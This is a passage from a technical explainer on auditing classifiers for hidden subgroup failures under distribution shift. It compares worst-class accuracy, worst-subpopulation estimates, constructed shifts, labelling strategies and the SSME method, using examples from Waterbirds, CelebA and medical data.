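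The pictures in a candidate group are also not a random sample of either kind. On CelebA, 92% of the mistakes that Han and Zou examined involved women with short hair whom the method had classed as men. If the classifier under test also treats short hair as a sign of a man, it may do worse on these women than on blond women in general. The perturbation test flags the most fragile minority pictures, which may be harder to classify than the 30% it missed. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) examines this kind of error for people whose group membership is known only as a probability. Earlier work covered only how often an outcome occurs in a group, not measures that compare predictions with true labels, such as the false negative rate, so the paper derives a general formula for the bias and a range of plausible values.

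A coherent group with confirmed low accuracy may not reflect a separate fault in the model. *HiBug2* (2025) describes an experiment in which fixing one slice also improved accuracy on partly overlapping slices, which suggests they shared a weakness. A search that finds nothing is even less conclusive. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino, their own method, could give practitioners a false sense of security. Domino missed 64% of the slices they knew were there.

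A discovered group helps the tester choose which pictures to label. Waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the Waterbirds training pictures but 8% of those that Kumar's test flagged. If the same rates held for new pictures, labelling 100 flagged ones would turn up about eight waterbirds on land, compared with about one in a random hundred. Eight are enough to show that such birds exist and that the model gets some of them wrong. Measuring the model's accuracy on them requires more labels, including some for pictures that the test did not flag.

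## What a limited number of labels adds before deployment

It makes sense for a tester to start with the labels already in the source data, which are free. Labelling target pictures takes time and money, and finding enough members of a rare group can mean labelling thousands of them.

### Class labels without group labels

Source data always have class labels, but often nobody has recorded the attribute. The tester can then measure accuracy on each class but not on each group. The accuracy on a class $y$ is a weighted average of the accuracies on its groups,

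$$\mathrm{Acc}_y = \sum_a P(a \mid y)\,\mathrm{Acc}_{y,a} \;\ge\; \min_a \mathrm{Acc}_{y,a},$$

where $a$ is the attribute. Worst-class accuracy can therefore never be below worst-group accuracy on the same data. If the worst class falls short of a required accuracy, the worst group does too.

High accuracy on the worst class is only weak evidence of high accuracy on the worst group. With backgrounds in the training proportions, Kumar's network is right on 91.8% of waterbirds but only 57.3% of those over land. If half of the waterbirds were over land, as in the test set, its accuracy on the class would be 75.5%. The same network would therefore pass a rule requiring 80% under the training proportions but fail it under the test proportions.

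Class labels narrow the range of possible group accuracies. Waterbirds on land are 5% of the waterbirds in the training set, so 99% accuracy on all waterbirds guarantees at least 80% accuracy for those on land. Without class labels, the same guarantee requires an overall accuracy of 99.8%.

Worst-class accuracy is more useful for choosing between models. *Change is Hard* tested this with more than 10,000 models, trained with 20 methods on 12 datasets. For each training run, the researchers checked which stopping point each selection rule would choose. They then compared its worst-group accuracy on the test set with that of the best available stopping point. The table gives the average loss in percentage points:

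| Selection rule | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert | CXRMultisite | NICO++ | All 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 0.8 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| Highest average of class accuracies | 1.3 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 3.4 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 7.2 | 18.6 | 30.9 | 8.2 | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Lowest calibration error | 11.0 | 20.5 | 20.3 | 8.2 | 20.0 | 17.9 |

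Selecting by worst-class accuracy lost only 2.4 points on average. Part of that loss is probably chance, because the comparison used the test labels to pick the best stopping point. A tester who planned to rely on confidence and so chose the best-calibrated model would have lost 17.9 points on the worst group (last row).

The rule works well when a model has low accuracy on a whole class, as on CheXpert, where about 90% of the images show illness. It works less well on CXRMultisite, which combines X-rays from two hospitals, with 90% of the pneumonia patients coming from one and 90% of the healthy patients from the other. Accuracy on each class therefore mostly reflects the majority group in that class.

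The chosen model can also be poor even when the loss is small. On CheXpert, the rule lost 0.4 points, but standard training with this rule gave a worst-group accuracy of 41.7%.

The result on Waterbirds may be too favorable, because its validation and test sets contain a much larger share of minority pictures than its training set. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* used a harsher design, with little data and a spurious correlation as strong in the validation set as in the training set. It concludes that the scarcity of minority examples made model selection unreliable. For example, suppose the validation set contains 11 waterbirds on land, about what a random fifth of the training set would supply, and two models are right on 60% and 70% of such birds. If their mistakes are independent and a coin toss settles ties, the worse model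 will come out ahead about 30% of the time.

Newer methods that train without group labels may still need them to select a model. The method in *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, learns from class labels alone, then refits the last layer on validation data with group labels and chooses the version with the highest worst-group accuracy. Its average worst-group accuracy was 87.0%, against 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. Wang and colleagues point out that a version with low worst-group accuracy before refitting can have the highest afterwards. Testers should therefore measure the exact model that people will use, after every adjustment.

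### The worst subpopulation of a given size

If the source data include other recorded attributes, such as location, age or time of day, a tester can look for failures without deciding in advance which groups matter. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) estimate how badly a model does on the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data.

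The tester first chooses a set of attributes $Z$. Let $\mu(Z)$ be the model's error rate among examples with those attributes. The worst subpopulation of size $\alpha$ consists of the examples with the highest $\mu(Z)$, and its error rate is

$$W_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q(1-t)\,dt,$$

where $q(u)$ is the value that $\mu(Z)$ stays below for a share $u$ of the examples. In finance, the same quantity measures the average loss in the worst few percent of cases.

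For Kumar's network in the training proportions, the worst-case accuracies are as follows:

| Size of subpopulation | $Z$ is class and background | $Z$ is background only |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 57.3% | 91.3% |
| 5% | 73.0% | 91.3% |
| 10% | 83.3% | 91.3% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 91.3% |

When the attributes are class and background, the worst 5% of the data is almost exactly the two minority groups combined. The table also shows that a subpopulation must make up 7.6% of the data before the model is sure to reach 80% accuracy on it. When background is the only attribute, the method finds no subpopulation worse than the water pictures as a whole, so the choice of attributes matters as much as the choice of size.

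#### Two stages

A tester can see whether the model got each example right but cannot see $\mu(Z)$. Simply collecting the mistakes would not work, because a model with 5% error would then always have a "worst 5%" with zero accuracy. Li and colleagues use two stages:

1. On one part of the labelled data, train a second model to predict the first model's errors from the attributes.
2. On the other part, use these predictions to pick out the worst share $\alpha$. Average their predicted errors, then correct the average by the difference between actual and predicted errors.

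The parts then swap roles, and the final estimate is the average over the swaps. The correction brings the result close to the actual error rate of the examples the second model rated worst. If the second model ranks examples badly, the second stage measures the wrong subpopulation, and the estimated error tends to be too low.

With large samples, the method gives valid confidence intervals as long as the second model's predictions approach $\mu(Z)$ fast enough. Li and colleagues also prove a bound for finite samples, which depends on how well the second model predicts errors on new examples. The bound allows $Z$ to be as complex as an image or a text description, but it is proportional to $1/\alpha$, so it becomes ten times as wide when $\alpha$ falls from 10% to 1%.

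One test used models that predict the right dose of the blood thinner warfarin for 4,788 patients. On the worst 5%, the models' squared error was as much as six times the average. In another test, four networks classified satellite images by land use. All four were about 60% accurate on images from before 2014, and one based on CLIP had the best estimated worst-case performance. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP network was 56% accurate, compared with 51% to 53% for the others. For Africa, where all four did worst, it was 38% accurate, compared with 31% to 33%.

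The network that ranked best on a measurement using only source data later did best, while the network with the lowest average source loss later had the lowest accuracy. This is encouraging, but it is one comparison of four networks, and earlier work had already found CLIP to be robust.

#### Groups absent from the source

The worst-case estimate for size $\alpha$ also applies beyond the source data, to any target setting in which no combination of attributes is more than $1/\alpha$ times as common as in the source, provided the error rate for each combination stays the same. With $\alpha = 5\%$, a combination can be up to 20 times as common. If waterbirds on land could rise from 1.2% of the pictures to 50%, the tester would need an $\alpha$ of about 2.3%.

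Every subpopulation in this method is part of the source data, so no choice of $\alpha$ covers a group missing from that data, such as a species that never occurs there. The method would also miss a change within a group, such as a new mix of species among the waterbirds on land, unless the attributes recorded the species.

### Tests on constructed shifts

A tester who knows what will change can sometimes create that change in labelled source data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) does this for deployed models that use tabular data. Its main example is a model that predicts which users will cancel a music subscription.

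Suppose the recorded activity of many users drops to zero. The users may have stopped listening, or the system may have failed to match them with their listening records. The data look alike, but only in the first case are these users more likely to cancel. Leest and colleagues compared two existing estimators with the assumption that performance had not changed. One reweights the labelled records, and the other uses optimal transport to match current records with labelled ones. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1:

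| What changed | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The system lost activity records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimator did well only when its assumption about the change was right. When both changes occurred, assuming no change worked better than using either estimator.

Their own method combines the two kinds of change:

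1. Use the system's logs to find out what went wrong with the data, for example that age is missing for 60% of users.
2. Introduce the same fault into the labelled records.
3. Reweight those records to match the current users, using only fields that the fault did not affect.
4. Run the model on the altered records and compare its predictions with the known labels.

On 12 public datasets with missing fields, this method's accuracy estimates were off by 1.7 points, compared with 2.6 for reweighting and 3.4 for assuming no change. But in a 12-week simulation of the music service, it missed a sharp drop in week 8. The share of users who cancelled had nearly doubled from the week before, and the constructed changes did not reproduce the effect. Leest and colleagues report only overall performance, so how well the method estimates worst-group accuracy is unknown.

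A tester could apply the same idea to image classifiers before deployment by cutting waterbirds out of held-out source pictures and pasting them onto forest backgrounds, as Sagawa and colleagues did to make Waterbirds. Each new picture keeps the bird's correct label, so a few hundred birds would supply as many labelled members of the rarest group. If accuracy falls when only the background changes, the model relies on the background. A good result is weaker evidence, because pasted birds may be easier to recognise than real ones half hidden by branches, and the test covers only the changes that testers thought to construct.

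### How many labels an audit takes

The most direct evidence comes from labelling target pictures. If a model is right on a share $m$ of a group and the tester labels $n$ randomly chosen members, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}}.$$

At 60% accuracy, 100 labels give a margin of error of about 10 points, and 400 labels give one of about 5. These labels must all come from the group. If the group makes up 5% of the target pictures, the tester has to label about 2,000 random pictures to find 100 members.

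A tester who needs only a pass-or-fail decision can often use fewer labels. Suppose a rule requires 80% accuracy on every group. If the model's true accuracy on a group is 60%, about 35 labels from that group give an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the model fails. If its true accuracy is 85%, the tester needs about 370 labels for the same chance of showing that it passes. If the group makes up 5% of the pictures, getting those labels takes about 700 random pictures in the first case and 7,400 in the second. Labeling in batches therefore makes sense, because the tester can stop once a failure is clear, provided the statistical test allows for repeated checks.

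### Which pictures to label

#### Sampling by attribute

If the attribute is visible without labelling, as a background often is, the tester can sample only pictures with the relevant one. How much this saves depends on how rare the background is. In the Waterbirds training proportions, finding 100 members of each minority group would take roughly this many labels:

| Group | Random sampling | Sampling only its background |
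|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on water | 2,600 | 670 |
| Waterbirds on land | 8,600 | 6,300 |

Sampling by background reduces the number of labels needed to find landbirds on water by about three quarters, because only a quarter of the pictures show water. The reduction is only about a quarter for waterbirds on land, because most pictures show land and nearly all the birds in them are landbirds. Sampling this way works best when the attribute alone defines the group, such as all scans from one type of scanner, because finding 100 members then takes only 100 labels.

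Sorting the land pictures by the model's prediction before labeling them helps little, because the waterbirds that Kumar's network missed are still scattered among its many "landbird" predictions. If 1,000 pictures were drawn at random from a large set of land pictures and labeled, the estimate of accuracy on waterbirds would have a standard error of about 12 points. Splitting the labels into 100 for "waterbird" predictions and 900 for "landbird" predictions would reduce the standard error only to about 10 points.

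#### Sampling by low confidence

Another common approach is to label the pictures on which the model is least confident. In the earlier example of 10,000 pictures, 485 fell below the ATC threshold, and 100 of those came from a minority group with 500 members. Labelling them would find minority pictures four times as fast as random sampling. But these 100 may not be typical of their group. Suppose the model is more often wrong when it is confident, as Jones and colleagues found on the worst group in CelebA:

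| Minority pictures | Number | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the 485 least confident | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| All others | 400 | 220 | 55% |
| Total | 500 | 300 | 60% |

The tester would measure 80% on a group where the true accuracy is 60%. To correct this bias, the tester can give every picture a known chance of selection and weight each labelled picture by the inverse of that chance. For example, the tester could label all 485 uncertain pictures and a random tenth of the rest, counting each picture from the rest ten times. This takes about 1,440 labels and gives a standard error of 6.0 points, compared with 5.3 if the same number of pictures were chosen at random. Concentrating on uncertain pictures makes the estimate slightly less precise in this case because most of the mistakes are among the other pictures.

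#### Sampling by disagreement

Labelling the pictures on which two models disagree has a similar weakness. In a two-class task, exactly one of the models is right on each such picture. The labels are enough to calculate how much more accurate one model is than the other on the target data, because the pictures on which the models agree add equally to both accuracies. But they do not measure the mistakes the models share. Two models with the same error rate on a group will each be right on half of their disagreements, whether they each get 5% or 40% of the group wrong.

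*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that uses a single model's predictions to choose which examples to label. On a set of online comments, the method's accuracy estimates were off by 7.2 points with 20 labels and 7.5 points with 100. When examples were chosen at random, the error fell from 6.0 points to 2.4. This suggests that random sampling is a hard baseline to beat, although the comparison covers only overall accuracy and one implementation, so it does not rule out better ways of choosing.

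### Combining a few labels with many models' scores

The main proposal of Shanmugam and colleagues is semi-supervised model evaluation (SSME), which stretches a small labelled sample by using unlabelled examples and several models at once. The labelled and unlabelled examples must come from the same distribution, so for an audit the labels have to come from the target data. SSME works as follows:

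1. Run every model on every example and record all the class probabilities.
2. Give each unlabelled example a provisional label, based on the models' average probabilities.
3. For each class, estimate how the models' scores are distributed among its examples.
4. Use these distributions to recalculate the probability that each unlabelled example belongs to each class. Labelled examples keep their true labels.
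5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times.
6. Draw labels for the unlabelled examples from the final probabilities, calculate accuracy or any other measure, and average over many draws.

With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples, SSME's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.5 points across five two-class tasks in medicine, chemistry and content moderation. The closest competing method was off by 3.4 points, and estimates from the 20 labels alone were off by about 6. SSME with 20 labels measured calibration as well, on average, as 539 labels alone.

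SSME's advantage over using labels alone shrinks as the number of labels grows. It reduced the error by a factor of 5.6 with 20 labels, 3.0 with 50 and 1.6 with 100. On the chemistry task, 100 labels alone gave an error of 2.0 points, less than the 2.4 for SSME, whose error had not fallen as labels were added. That error probably comes from SSME's assumptions about the scores, which more labels do little to correct.

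#### Results on patient subgroups

Shanmugam and colleagues also estimated performance on subgroups of emergency patients. The models predicted which patients would die in hospital or need intensive care within 12 hours. With 20 labels, SSME reduced the estimation error by a factor of 5.3 for groups defined by sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age, compared with using the labels alone. These figures are averages over four measures of performance.

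These are large gains, but labels alone are a weak baseline here. With only 20 labels, a subgroup often had none, and the baseline then used the estimate for all patients. For race and age, a simpler method that recalibrates one model at a time did almost as well as SSME.

The subgroups are also defined only by an attribute, such as sex, and contain both ill and healthy patients. SSME fits a single relation between scores and labels to all patients and applies it to each subgroup, which can make its estimates very inaccurate when a group is also defined by the label.

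Kumar's network shows how large the error could be. Suppose SSME used only this network's predicted classes and learned the overall relation perfectly. In the training proportions, 2.5% of the birds that the network labels "landbird" are waterbirds, so SSME would assume 2.5% over land too. The true share there is 0.7%. The estimates would be:

| Pictures | True accuracy | SSME estimate |
|---|---|---|
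| All | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Land background | 99.0% | 97.5% |
| Waterbirds on land | 57.3% | 32% |

The estimate is exact overall and close for land pictures, but 25 points too low for the worst group. With other proportions, it could be too high. Fitting a separate relation for each background would remove this error but require labels for each one.

More models help only if they add information, and an exact copy of another model adds none. In the five tasks, the average correlation between the models' scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.93. If every model gives a waterbird on land the same scores as a landbird, SSME will treat it as a landbird, as the agreement-based estimators do.

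### Choosing a method

The table below lists the options for a tester deciding whether a model will fail on a group. The first row covers the label-free estimators, and the others run roughly from the cheapest labels to the most expensive.

| Data held | Method | What it can establish | Warning sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled source data and unlabelled target data | Confidence, agreement or a trained critic | A rough figure or limit for overall accuracy, if the method's assumptions hold | Confident mistakes on source data; agreement that does not follow a line; a straight line from nearly identical models |
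| Source data with class labels only | Worst-class accuracy | That a model fails, if its worst class does; which of several models to prefer | Each class comes almost entirely from one background, hospital or other setting |
| Source data with class and attribute labels | Accuracy on each held-out source group | Worst-group accuracy in the new setting, if each group looks the same there | Very few examples in a group; target pictures unlike any source group |
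| Labelled source data with many recorded attributes | Worst subpopulation of a given size | The lowest accuracy on any part of the source data of that size, as defined by those attributes | The second model cannot predict errors on new examples; the result changes greatly with the choice of attributes |
| Labelled source data and a known future change | Constructed shift | That a model fails under that change | Artificial examples look unlike real ones; the target differs in ways the test did not reproduce |
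| A few random target labels, many unlabelled examples and several models | SSME | Overall accuracy, and often accuracy on groups defined by an attribute alone | The models make the same mistakes; the estimate for a group conflicts with its labelled examples |
| About 100 random target labels from the group itself | Direct audit | The group's accuracy to within about 10 points | The tester chose pictures by confidence or disagreement without weighting them |
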